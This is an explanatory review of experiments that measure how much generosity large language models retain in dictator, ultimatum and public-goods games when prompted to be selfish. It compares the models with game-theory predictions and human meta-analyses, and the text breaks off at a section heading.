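# How much language models still share when told to be selfish: dictator, ultimatum and public-goods games

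## The three games, what self-interest predicts and what people do

The dictator game, the ultimatum game and the public-goods game are standard economics experiments in which participants decide how much money to keep and how much to let others have. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several people do, predicts exactly what a participant who cares only about their own money would do. Real people depart widely from that prediction, and economists have been measuring the difference since the early 1980s.

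Researchers now put the same games to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some add a selfish instruction, meaning any text in the prompt that tells the model to pursue only its own payoff or to act as a selfish person. A neutral prompt describes the same game with no instruction about motives. Results differ considerably between models, as some comply almost fully while others still give money away, offer more than they need to, turn down low offers or pay into a common pool. Residual generosity is what a model gives up for others under a selfish instruction, beyond what a payoff maximiser would give up. Judging its size requires both the self-interest prediction, which is the choice game theory derives for a player who cares only about its own money, and the human baseline, which is how people behave on average in the same game.

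Most of the players are instruction-tuned models, which learned from raw text and were then trained further to follow requests and behave acceptably. Such a model plays by reading the rules and answering with a number, usually for no real money. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, described the games to ten models, told them to return only the amount they proposed, and gave each model each version of the prompt 150 times. The repetition is needed because a model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different numbers. These 150 answers are repeated draws from a single system, so they are not equivalent to answers from 150 people.

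### The dictator game

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum *w* and decides how much of it, *x*, to give to a second player, who has no say. The dictator keeps *w* − *x*. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an instruction-tuned Llama model 100 units to divide between itself and an anonymous recipient.

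A dictator who cares only about its own money gives 0, because giving money away brings nothing back. Every positive gift is therefore a dominated choice, meaning that another available choice earns the dictator more whatever the other players do. Because the recipient cannot respond, the dictator has no need to placate anyone, and economists commonly treat the size of the gift as a measure of altruism.

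### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers *x* out of a sum *w*, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, the proposer gets *w* − *x* and the responder gets *x*. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. For example, if the sum is $10 and the responder accepts an offer of $3, the proposer gets $7 and the responder gets $3.

Economists solve the game by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first and then stepping back. The responder moves last and compares *x* with zero, so a responder who wants only money accepts any positive amount. A proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount possible, $1 if the players deal in whole dollars. (An offer of exactly zero leaves the responder indifferent, and the usual convention is to predict the smallest positive offer.)

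A responder could threaten to refuse any offer under $4. If the proposer believed the threat, offering $4 would be the best reply, and neither player could gain by changing plans alone. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a Nash equilibrium. They discard this one because the threat is empty. A responder who wants only money and is offered $1 does better by taking it. An equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats is called subgame perfect. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) gives the subgame perfect prediction for this game, which is that the proposer makes the lowest positive offer and the responder accepts any positive offer.

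Their statement assumes that both players maximise their own payoff and that both know this about each other. Suppose a proposer expects the responder to accept $1 only half the time but always to accept $4. The low offer earns the proposer 0.5 × $9 = $4.50 on average and the higher offer earns $6, so a selfish proposer offers $4. An offer well above the minimum can therefore be purely selfish, depending on what the proposer believes about the responder. A prompt that tells a model to be a selfish proposer may leave open what kind of responder it faces. Polachek and colleagues avoid this problem with a weaker prediction, that a payoff maximiser with any sense of strategy should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as it gives in the dictator game, where nobody can retaliate.

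In the ultimatum game, rejecting a positive offer always costs the responder money, so it never maximises their payoff. Experimenters can either present a particular offer and record whether the responder accepts it, or ask in advance for the minimum acceptable offer, the smallest share the responder would take. The second approach is a form of what economists call the strategy method, because it shows how the responder would answer every possible offer. A payoff maximiser's minimum acceptable offer is the smallest positive amount. A higher minimum departs from self-interest, but it is hard to call generous, because a rejection leaves the proposer with nothing too.

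### The public-goods game

In the linear public-goods game each of *N* players holds an endowment and decides how much of it to pay into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a number *M* and divides the product equally among all *N* players, including those who paid nothing. A player with endowment *E* who contributes *c* therefore earns

*E* − *c* + (*M*/*N*) × (sum of all contributions).

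The fraction *M*/*N* is the marginal per-capita return, what a player gets back from each unit it pays in. Take four players with 20 units each and a multiplier of 1.6, so that the return is 0.4. If each player either pays in everything or keeps everything, the payoffs are these:

| Players who contribute all 20 | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each player who keeps all 20 |
|---|---|---|
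| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

A contributor who decides to keep the money moves one row down and one column across, which raises the payoff by 12 in every case (from 32 to 44, 24 to 36, 16 to 28 or 8 to 20). Each unit contributed costs 1 and returns 0.4, so keeping all 20 units avoids a net loss of 0.6 on each. The other three players' choices change the contributor's payoff but not the gain from switching. Whenever the marginal per-capita return is below 1, contributing is a dominated choice, and self-interest predicts that everyone will contribute zero in a single round. The group does best when everyone contributes fully, as long as the multiplier exceeds 1; here four contributors earn 32 each and four non-contributors earn 20 each. If the return were above 1, a selfish player would contribute everything, so an experimenter must check the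 return before reading contributions as a sign of generosity.

Many experiments repeat the game, but selfish players would still contribute nothing in any round if everyone knows which round is the last. A selfish player would contribute early only to encourage others to contribute later, and backward induction rules this out. Suppose there are ten rounds. No round follows the tenth, so the single-round argument applies and a selfish player contributes nothing, whatever happened before. In round nine, players know that no one will contribute in round ten, so no one can reward a contribution or punish its absence, and they contribute nothing then either. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every earlier round.

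The argument depends on the players' confidence in one another. With a return of 0.4, a player who contributes an extra unit in an early round loses 0.6, and recovers it if the contribution leads the others to put in a total of 1.5 extra units later (1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6). A selfish player who expects the others to match contributions may find this a reasonable bet, and has even more reason to take it when the end of the game is unknown. Without any assumption about the others, self-interest predicts a contribution of zero only in the single-round version or in the last round of a repeated one.

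### What people do

People playing for real money give, offer and contribute far more than self-interest predicts. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), the standard meta-analysis, pooled earlier experiments and found that dictators give away about 28 percent of the sum on average. Zhang and colleagues use that figure as the human comparison for their model. Few individuals match the average, since somewhat more than a third of dictators gave nothing, about one in six gave exactly half, and most of the others gave something in between. A model that gave 28 percent every time would therefore match the human mean but not the spread of human choices.

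Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann re-examined Engel's meta-analysis in 2014 and found it robust with one important exception, the effect of letting the dictator take money from the recipient as well as give it. Engel reported no statistically significant effect of that option, but Zhang and Ortmann found that it significantly lowers giving. How much people give therefore depends on the choices they are offered, so a comparison with a model is fair only if both had the same choices.

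The main source for the ultimatum game is *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003; published in *Experimental Economics* in 2004), which collected 75 results from 37 papers covering 25 countries. On average, proposers offered 40.4 percent of the sum and responders rejected 16.2 percent of offers. The average offer varied moderately between experiments, with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points and a range of 26 to 58 percent. Rejection rates varied much more, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points and a range of 0 to 40 percent.

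Those standard deviations measure how much experiments differ from one another. The papers seldom reported how much individual offers varied within an experiment, and Oosterbeek and colleagues regretted this, calling averages a crude summary of ultimatum data. Comparing the spread of 150 answers from one model with the figure of 5.9 therefore doesn't show whether the model's answers vary more or less than people's. The extreme averages also come from small groups. The 26 percent came from 21 participants in Peru dividing $160, and an average of 51 percent, near the top of the range, came from 11 participants in Japan.

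The results depended on several features of the experiment, some of which matter for interpreting a model's answers. Responders became about half a percentage point less likely to reject for each additional percentage point of the sum they were offered. When the sum was larger, proposers offered a smaller share and responders rejected less often. Raising the stake from the smallest in the data, a tiny fraction of a percent of annual income per head, to the largest, almost 18 percent, lowered the share offered only modestly, by less than 6 percentage points. A 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues in villages in Northeast India, which Polachek and colleagues later adapted for models, varied the stake a thousandfold among 916 participants, up to about 1,600 hours of local wages. As the stake grew, proposers there also offered smaller shares and responders rejected fewer low offers.

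The way responders were asked mattered more, with a rejection rate about 13 points higher in experiments that had them state a minimum in advance than in experiments that showed them an actual offer. Comparing a model's stated minimum with human rejections of actual offers therefore mixes two methods that give different results even among people. The meta-analysis also excluded studies with no real money at stake. Its averages describe people who could lose money by being generous or by rejecting low offers out of pride, whereas a model loses no money in a hypothetical game.

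Proposers offer 40 percent of the sum on average, while dictators give 28 percent. Part of the proposers' offer is probably meant to avoid rejection, since Polachek and colleagues note that people often reject offers below 20 percent. The 12-point difference is only a rough guide to the size of that part, because the two averages come from different participants, stakes and laboratories.

People in public-goods experiments start about halfway between the selfish choice and the generous one. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West gathered 237 linear public-goods games with 17,940 participants. First-round contributions averaged 49 percent of the endowment, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean of 47.2 to 51.0, though individual contributions varied far more widely. Contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points a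 round, which would bring them to about 27 percent in round ten if the decline were linear. By the final round of such games, roughly 70 percent of people contribute nothing, while the rest still contribute even though no future round could reward them. Some of the early contributions may be mistakes that players correct with experience, as Burton-Chellew and West argue. A model that answers once has no earlier rounds to learn from, so its answer is best compared with the human first-round average of 49 percent rather than an average over a whole session.

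*Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003), a meta-analysis of 27 studies with 711 groups, found that people contributed more when the marginal per-capita return was higher, when they could communicate, when the group stayed the same, and when the instructions framed the choice positively. Children contributed more than adults. Contributions were lower when endowments were unequal, when participants had experience of the game, and when the experimenter first asked them what they expected others to do. If people were purely self-interested, most of these factors would make no difference. A payoff maximiser contributes nothing whether the return is 0.3 or 0.75, because both are below 1. People give more at the higher return, perhaps because each unit they contribute then loses them less and benefits the others more. A model's contribution is therefore hard to interpret without knowing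 the return that the experimenter chose.

### A utility function for people who dislike inequality

Economists have tried to account for these departures with reciprocity, anger, spite, frustration and several other motives. The account that experiments on models borrow most readily is inequity aversion, a preference that counts unequal payoffs as a cost whether one is ahead or behind. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt gave it a simple form in 1999. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe use a version with an additional term for morality; with that term set to zero, a player's utility in a two-person game is

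*U* = own payoff − *a* × (amount by which one is behind) − *b* × (amount by which one is ahead).

Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time, and neither applies when payoffs are equal. The weight *a* measures how much a player minds having less than the other, and *b* measures how much the player minds having more. A pure payoff maximiser has *a* = *b* = 0, so a model that fully follows a selfish instruction should behave as if both weights were zero. Researchers have also estimated the two weights from models' choices.

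The formula turns a dictator's decision into a test of *b*. Let the sum be 1 and the gift *s*, with *s* no larger than one half. The dictator keeps 1 − *s* and is ahead by 1 − 2*s*, which gives a utility of

1 − *s* − *b*(1 − 2*s*) = (1 − *b*) + *s*(2*b* − 1).

Up to the equal split, raising *s* increases utility if 2*b* − 1 is positive, that is, if *b* exceeds one half. Giving more than half costs the dictator money and leaves them behind, so no one with these preferences does it. A dictator with *b* above one half therefore splits equally, and one with *b* below one half gives nothing. With $10 and *b* = 0.6, keeping everything yields a utility of 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4 and an equal split yields 5, so the dictator splits. At *b* = 0.4, keeping everything yields 6 and an equal split still yields 5, so the dictator keeps it all.

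The formula also fits people worst here, where it predicts that dictators either keep everything or give half. It accounts for the clusters at zero and half, but not for the many dictators who give 20 or 30 percent, unless their *b* is exactly one half and they are indifferent between all these gifts. A curved penalty instead of a straight-line one would allow gifts in between. If a language model's answers bunch around a value between zero and half, the simple version will misdescribe its behaviour whatever the value of *b*.

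For responders the weight that counts is *a*. A responder offered a share *s* below one half gets *s* by accepting and falls behind by 1 − 2*s*, for a utility of *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*). Rejecting leaves both players with zero, hence equal, for a utility of 0. Accepting is better when

*s*(1 + 2*a*) > *a*, or *s* > *a*/(1 + 2*a*).

So the responder rejects any share below *a*/(1 + 2*a*). With *a* = 0.5, the threshold is a quarter of the sum. Out of $10, the responder rejects $2, which is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 to them, and accepts $3, which is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. As *a* grows, the threshold approaches one half but never reaches it, so even a responder who hates getting less than the proposer accepts an equal split.

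The same logic applies to the public-goods game if, as Fehr and Schmidt assumed, a player in a larger group averages the penalty over the other members. If everyone contributes the same amount and one player then holds back a unit, that player gains 1 minus the marginal per-capita return in money but moves one unit ahead of everybody else, which carries a penalty of *b*. The player therefore does better by contributing only if *b* is larger than 1 minus the return. That means *b* must be above 0.6 when the return is 0.4, but only above 0.25 when the return is 0.75, which fits Zelmer's finding that people contribute more when the return is higher.

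The word "fairness" can refer to both *a* and *b*. A player with a positive *b* will give up money so that someone else has more, while a player with a positive *a* will give up money so that someone else has less. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat a positive *a* as equivalent to spite in the ultimatum game. They show that, in their model, a responder sets a positive minimum if and only if it has some spite. Moral concern can raise the minimum but cannot produce one alone. When they applied the model to experimental data on people and sorted them into three types, two types had a positive minimum. One of these gives nothing in the dictator game and the other gives a substantial share. A player with a high minimum acceptable offer may therefore be either stingy or generous, and the two can be told apart by how much the same player gives as a dictator.

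## What a selfish instruction says, and how the remaining generosity is measured

A selfish instruction is a prompt meant to make a model maximise only its own payoff. Researchers have worded these prompts quite differently, and some wordings don't rule out giving.

### How researchers word the instruction

The most direct selfish instructions give the model an objective. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) began the prompt of a public-goods game with "Prioritize maximizing your self-payoff", and in a later set of games they reworded this as "Maximize your individual point accumulation". Other instructions give the model a preference. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) told models "You only care about your own payoff", and *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a similar sentence about the player's "final cash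 payoff".

An objective or preference of this kind specifies a payoff function to maximize, and the rules of the game determine which choices maximize it. "Prioritize" is a little weaker than "only", since a player can put their own payoff first and still care about the other player's second. The difference hardly matters in these games, because a dictator who puts their own payoff first gives nothing. It would matter only when two choices give the player the same payoff, such as accepting or rejecting an ultimatum offer of exactly zero.

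Zhang and colleagues assigned a trait instead, with the sentence "You are a selfish decision maker", and checked the result with the synonym "egoistic". Their generous prompt differs from the selfish one by a single word, so any gap in giving must come from that word. But a trait doesn't name a quantity to maximise. In ordinary speech, a selfish person gives less than they should, but might still give away $10 out of $100 for appearances. A model that imitates this person will still show some generosity, although it has arguably done what the prompt asked. Trait words can also have the opposite effect. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where defecting pays more in any single round but mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. Two of their five models, Qwen3 235B-A22B and Grok 4.20, cooperated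 more under "You are selfish" than under "You are cooperative" at every payoff scale.

Asking a model to play a selfish character is a looser instruction still. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, gave three versions of GPT-3.5 a role to play before the game began. The selfish roles were "a shrewd businessperson" with an eye for personal profit, a cunning strategist who puts their own success above all else, and a calculating politician who seeks power and influence. The descriptions don't mention the game's payoffs, because Phelps and Russell wanted roles they could reuse in other games. A politician seeking influence might well give money away to get it.

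Phelps and Russell had a separate group of competitive characters, including a ruthless equities trader and an athlete who wants to win at any cost. They expected these characters to try mainly to keep the partner's payoff low. They expected the selfish characters to cooperate sometimes in a repeated game, to win the partner's trust and then exploit it. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, the selfish characters did cooperate more often, in 41 percent of rounds compared with 34 percent for the competitive ones.

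The word "selfish" can suggest a payoff maximiser or a rival who mainly wants not to lose, and the two don't always act alike. Both keep everything in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, a payoff maximiser accepts $3 out of $10, but a rival rejects it, and an experimenter could easily mistake that rejection for a sense of fairness. In a public-goods game with a marginal per-capita return above 1, a payoff maximiser contributes everything, while a rival contributes nothing because each unit contributed puts the contributor one unit further behind everyone else.

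Some experimenters put the selfish goal into the rules of the game. Phelps and Russell's dictator instructions state that "the object is to earn money for yourself", and every character received them, including the selfless philanthropist. They accepted the apparent contradiction so that only the character would vary between groups. As a result, even their control group, which had no selfish or generous character, did not have a neutral prompt. The difference between the control group and the selfish group shows the effect of adding a selfish character to a prompt that already sets a selfish goal.

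Prompts can also contain conflicting instructions. Phelps and Russell describe an ultimatum experiment in which Guo asked ChatGPT to pretend to be human and, in one condition, to prioritise profit maximisation and strategic thinking. A model that offers 40 percent under such a prompt, about the human average, may be disregarding the profit instruction, imitating a person or offering enough to avoid rejection.

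### Three measures of what is left

Call the model's average giving under the selfish instruction *g*, its average under a neutral prompt *n*, the human baseline *h* and the self-interest prediction *p*. Residual generosity then has three natural measures:

- distance from the self-interest prediction: *g* − *p*
- surviving fraction: (*g* − *p*) / (*n* − *p*)
- human ratio: (*g* − *p*) / (*h* − *p*)

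Suppose an invented model, A, gives 40 of 100 in the dictator game by default and 10 under a selfish instruction. The self-interest prediction is 0 and the human baseline is 28. The distance from the prediction is 10 points, the surviving fraction is 10/40, or 25 percent, and the human ratio is 10/28, or 0.36. One could accurately report that the model gives away only a tenth of the money, that the instruction cut its giving by three quarters, or that the model still gives more than a third of what people give. The choice of measure can also change which model looks more generous, as a second invented model, B, shows.

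| Invented model | Neutral prompt | Selfish instruction | Distance | Surviving fraction | Human ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 25% | 0.36 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 6 | 50% | 0.21 |

Model A gives away more money, but model B keeps a larger fraction of its usual giving. The surviving fraction is the better measure of how strongly the instruction works, while the distance is better for judging what the other player will receive. The surviving fraction is undefined for a model that gives nothing by default, unstable when default giving is small, and above 100 percent when the instruction makes the model give more.

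Distance and human ratio rank models in the same order within a game, because the human baseline is the same for all of them, but the two measures can diverge between games. If model A also put 10 of 100 units into a common pool, its distance would again be 10, but its human ratio would fall to 0.20, because people contribute about 49 percent in the first round. Its sacrifice would also be smaller, at six units, because a marginal per-capita return of 0.4 would give it four units back.

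The ultimatum game needs more care because the selfish prediction, *p*, isn't zero. If the smallest possible offer is 1 of 100, an offer of 10 is 9 points above *p*, and the human ratio is 9/39.4, or 0.23. If the proposer expects rejections, *p* is higher, and an offer of 10 may not exceed it at all.

Horton and colleagues used games with only two options, so the remaining generosity can be measured by how often the model's choice differs from that of an agent who follows the selfish instruction perfectly. In one game, the model can take 600 and leave 400 to the other player, or take 300 and leave 700. An agent maximising its own payoff takes the 600, so leaving 400 to the other player does not count as generosity.

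### Why people are an uneven yardstick

Participants in a paid dictator game keep every dollar they don't give away, but nobody tells them to be selfish. A model given a selfish instruction usually has no money at stake. Economists seldom tell participants what to want, because the experiment is supposed to reveal their motives. The human ratio therefore compares a model told to be selfish with people acting on their own motives.

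The nearest human equivalent to a selfish instruction is a lesson in self-interest. In *The rapid evolution of homo economicus* (Ifcher and Zarghamee, 2018), 276 students at Santa Clara University played the games for real money, read a short text about game theory, and played again without having learned the first results. For 87 students, the text explained that economists assume all individuals are self-interested and try to maximise their payments, using the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma as worked examples. Another 100 read a control text about how economists design games. The rest read about how people actually play, which had almost no effect. Each student had $20 to divide or contribute, and the smallest permitted ultimatum offer was $1. The surviving fractions below subtract that $1 from ultimatum offers.

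| Average choice | Before the self-interest lesson | After it | Surviving fraction | Surviving fraction, control lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift as dictator | $4.89 | $3.10 | 63% | 93% |
| Offer in the ultimatum game | $8.76 | $4.70 | 48% | 92% |
| Contribution to the common pool | $6.99 | $5.99 | 86% | 94% |

The lesson lowered gifts and offers significantly more than the control text did, but the fall in contributions didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Responders also lowered their minimum acceptable offer, from $4.37 to $2.65. The dictator result is the most informative, because the text never discussed that game and a dictator doesn't have to predict how anyone will respond. Learning that economists assume self-interest was apparently enough to cut giving by about a third. Proposers didn't earn more on average from their lower ultimatum offers, because responders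 rejected more of them.

A lesson is much weaker than an order. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, came closer to an order by asking participants outright for the behaviour they wanted. According to a World Bank blog post on the study, they told some dictators that they would be doing the researchers a favour by giving less than they normally would. Dictators gave 0.376 standard deviations less after such a request than under neutral wording, according to the study's online appendix. Gifts among Ifcher and Zarghamee's students had a standard deviation of roughly $4.70, so a shift of that size would lower the average gift by nearly $1.80 out of $20, about as much as the self-interest lesson did. The conversion is rough because the two studies had different participants.

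Even this effect may not be reliable. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, which covers 2,254 participants and includes a dictator game, reports that explicit hints about what the researchers hoped to see changed nothing. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also conclude from the existing evidence that such effects are limited. People seem fairly free to ignore an experimenter's wishes, whereas developers train instruction-tuned models to carry out requests. So a model that still gives a quarter of its usual amount under a direct order isn't necessarily more selfish than students who still give 63 percent of theirs after a lesson.

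The human ratio depends on which people the model is compared with. The invented model A's gift of 10 has a ratio of 0.36 against the usual baseline and 0.65 against the students, who gave 15.5 percent of the sum after the lesson.

### Averages and missing answers

All three measures are calculated from an average, which can be an amount the model never gives. For example, one model might give 10 of 100 every time, while another gives 50 in a fifth of its answers and nothing in the rest. Both average 10, but the first is always slightly generous, while the second usually follows the instruction fully and otherwise splits the money equally.

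Real answers can look much more like the second pattern. Phelps and Russell's dictators had five options but mostly gave either nothing or two dollars, which was half. The control group gave 18 percent on average, and its median gift was zero. Because the answers clustered this way, Phelps and Russell replaced their original statistical model with one that treats the options as ordered categories. The shares of answers at zero and at one half are more informative here than the mean alone. Also, no model can give less than zero in the standard game, so careless answers from a model that otherwise gives nothing can only raise its average.

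Some replies contain no usable number. Phelps and Russell left out refusals and invalid choices. Their design called for 1,620 dictator answers from each group, but the selfish group supplied 1,586 and the control group only 1,469. If the 151 missing control answers had all been zero, the control group's average would have been 16 percent, and if they had all been equal splits, 21 percent. The surviving fraction would also change, because this average is in its denominator.

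Zhang and colleagues calculated the average gift from the model's token probabilities instead of sampling answers. They took the ten most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), kept those that were valid amounts, rescaled their probabilities to add up to one and computed the average. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of answering 0, a 30 percent chance of answering 50 and a 20 percent chance of beginning a refusal. Dropping the refusal raises the other chances to 62.5 and 37.5 percent, so the average gift is 18.75. Counting the refusal as a gift of zero would give 15.

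When Han and colleagues couldn't read a reply, they asked again up to twice, then recorded a defection if they still couldn't. Missing answers can therefore only lower the measured cooperation, which makes the rule cautious for a study that reports unexpected cooperation. Similarly recording a refusal as zero in a dictator game could badly mislead, since a model that declined to play because it objected to acting selfishly would count as perfectly selfish.

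## The dictator game: how much models give when told to be selfish

In the dictator game, models told to be selfish have given away between almost none and about a fifth of the money. The highest figure comes from a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the lowest from four larger models that received a more direct instruction. The experiments also offered different choices and calculated giving differently, so the gap can't be attributed to the models alone.

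### How much is left

Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, to divide $100 with another player. They used the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message, to describe the model as a decision maker, a generous decision maker or a selfish decision maker. In the user's message, they asked for only a whole number. The model gave an average of 46.4 percent under the neutral prompt, 49.1 percent under the generous one and 22.1 percent under the selfish one.

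The distance from the self-interest prediction is 22.1 points. The surviving fraction is 22.1/46.4, or 48 percent, and the human ratio is 22.1/28, or 0.79. A model described as selfish therefore gave nearly four fifths of what people give without instructions on how to behave. It also gave more than the Santa Clara students after their lesson in self-interest, although the students' giving fell by a smaller proportion.

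The word "selfish" lowered Llama's gift by 24.3 points from its neutral level, while "generous" raised it by only 2.7. Llama's default is already close to an equal split, and with the generous persona it still didn't give more than half.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight reworded pairs of prompts. Three changed the sum, to $20, $70 or $128. Three changed the adjectives, to "generous" and "egoistic", "prosocial" and "selfish", or "prosocial" and "egoistic". The last two used "generous" and "egoistic" and also changed the task: one had the model allocate the money rather than divide it, and one described the number as the payment the other player would receive. In all eight pairs, the model gave more under the generous or prosocial version, so the gap doesn't depend on the number 100 or on the word "selfish".

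The check supports the direction of the effect better than the 22.1 percent level of giving, because Zhang and colleagues show the eight results as curves without stating the averages. All eight variations also assign a trait and ask only for a number. None tells the model to maximise its payoff, so they can't show how much of the 22.1 percent it would still give if directly ordered to.

Phelps and Russell found much less giving in an older generation of models. They used three versions of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in March, June and November 2023 and has long since replaced. The dictator had $4 and could give any whole number of dollars, which made five options. Each group consisted of 90 simulated participants, built from three role descriptions and 30 random combinations of details such as capital letters, the other player's pronoun and the order of the options. Every participant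 played three times with each version of the model at each of two temperatures. (Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is.)

| Group | Average share given | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 50% | 27 points |
| Cooperative | 38% | 50% | 23 points |
| Control | 18% | 0% | 27 points |
| Selfish | 5% | 0% | 19 points |
| Competitive | 3% | 0% | 15 points |

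The selfish characters gave slightly more than the competitive ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in any of the three versions. Both groups gave far less than the control group, whose members were either "a participant in a psychology experiment" or "a helpful assistant", or had no specified role.

The selfish group gave 5 percent and the control group gave 18 percent, so the selfish group gave 28 percent as much. That ratio probably overstates how much giving survives a selfish goal, because the control group also had the goal of earning money and gave only 0.64 of the human average. No group played without that goal, so the true ratio is unknown. Phelps and Russell mention an earlier experiment by Brookins and DeBacker in which GPT-3.5 played more fairly than people did. If GPT-3.5 gave more than the human average of 28 percent under a neutral prompt, the selfish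 characters gave less than 5/28, or 18 percent, of their default amount.

The goal had little effect when the role contradicted it, since the altruistic characters still gave away 44 percent. GPT-3.5 seems to have treated the role as its motive and the goal as part of the rules. This reading is more natural than counting the goal as a full selfish instruction, which would imply that the model disregarded it almost completely.

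The models that Horton and colleagues tested came closest to full compliance. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model each played six dictator games 100 times, choosing between two fixed divisions of money. The games come from experiments that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published in 2002. When told that they cared only about their own payoff, all four almost always picked the option that paid them more.

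Without the instruction to be selfish, GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek leaned towards the larger combined payoff, so the instruction removed nearly all of their tendency to give. Llama 3 70B already leaned towards the selfish option without it, so the fraction of its giving that remained under the instruction is not very informative.

Horton and colleagues first circulated the paper in April 2023 with results from several versions of GPT-3. Phelps and Russell note that only the newer versions responded to the assigned preferences, while the older ones answered the same way whatever the prompt told them to care about. The February 2026 revision moves those results to an appendix and replaces them with results from the four models above. An older GPT-3 model that gave something by default would have a surviving fraction of 100 percent, but only because it failed to use the instruction. A high surviving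 fraction can therefore come from incapacity as well as from a disposition to give.

Horton and colleagues also used the models that followed instructions to describe people. They mixed selfish agents with agents told to care only about fairness or only about the total payoff, and looked for the mixture that best matched the choices of Charness and Rabin's participants. Selfish agents made up between 51 and 56 percent of the best mixture, depending on the model, so people in these games chose roughly as if half of them were maximising their own payoff. The mixtures also predicted human choices in a different set of two-stage games with about half the squared error of models given no preference, which suggests that the proportions weren't specific to the first six games.

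The following table sets out the measures. The distance from the self-interest prediction is simply the gift.

| Model and selfish text | Gift under comparison prompt | Gift under selfish text | Surviving fraction | Human ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, "selfish" (Zhang and colleagues) | 46.4% | 22.1% | 48% | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5, money goal only (Phelps and Russell) | – | 18% | – | 0.64 |
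| GPT-3.5, money goal and selfish role | 18% (also has the goal) | 5% | 28%, probably overstated | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5, money goal and competitive role | 18% (also has the goal) | 3% | 17%, probably overstated | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek, "only care about your own payoff" (Horton and colleagues) | Favoured the larger total | Almost never gave | Near zero | Near zero |

A further experiment varied selfishness by degrees. Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, wrote one description of a person high in honesty-humility and another of a person low in it. Honesty-humility is a personality trait that covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and greed, so its low end is close to a selfish persona. The model had $100 worth of rewards to share with a coworker. For each word of the answer, Yeh and colleagues calculated the model's probabilities under both descriptions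 and combined them as

*P*(high) + λ × (*P*(high) − *P*(low)),

and then rescaled the result into a new set of probabilities. At λ = 0 the sum reduces to the high description, and at λ = −1 it reduces to the low one. They ran λ from −30 to 30 in steps of ten, so the lowest settings exaggerate the low description well beyond what it says.

Gifts rose with λ, with a correlation of 0.74, so giving shrinks as the character becomes greedier. The same procedure gave a correlation of 0.49 for agreeableness and about zero for emotionality, the same ranking that psychologists find in people. But the correlation doesn't show how much giving shrinks. It could be 0.74 whether gifts fell from $50 to nothing or only to $40, so it can't be converted into any of the three measures.

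### Averages made of zeros and halves

At least three quarters of the selfish characters' answers in Phelps and Russell's experiment were zero, since both the median and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the answers) were zero. The average was 5 percent because a minority of the answers were gifts of at least 25 percent, the smallest gift on offer.

The standard deviation shows that some of those answers gave away more than half. Suppose that no selfish character ever gave more than $2 of the $4. With an average of 5 percent, the answers would be most spread out if a tenth of them were equal splits and the rest were zeros, and the standard deviation would then be

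√(0.1 × 0.45² + 0.9 × 0.05²) = 0.15,

or 15 points. The reported figure is 19 points, which is possible only if some answers were above one half. If the only gifts were nothing, half and everything, the two statistics would imply that about 4.6 percent of the answers gave half and 2.7 percent gave everything. The competitive group's figures lead to the same conclusion. With an average of 3 percent and no gift above one half, the standard deviation could not exceed 12 points, and it was 15.

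When a model playing a ruthless equities trader is told to earn money and gives most of it away, a mix-up between options is a more plausible explanation than generosity, particularly since Phelps and Russell varied the labels and order of the options from one participant to the next. On the rough calculation above, gifts of everything would account for more than half of the selfish group's 5 points. *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) cites Engel's finding that 5.4 percent of human dictators also give everything, but those people weren't told to be ruthless or cunning, so their gifts are easier to interpret as generosity.

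Llama's average of 22.1 percent could likewise come from giving about $22 every time, or from splitting equally 44 percent of the time and giving nothing the other 56 percent.

Ma's results make a mixture of that kind plausible. He gave ten models random combinations of age, occupation, income and personality type, and had each play 10,000 games. Most models usually gave either nothing or half, although Llama 3.1 70B, a larger relative of Zhang and colleagues' model, had the most continuous spread. This is only indirect evidence, because none of his personas told a model to be selfish.

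### What models give without the instruction

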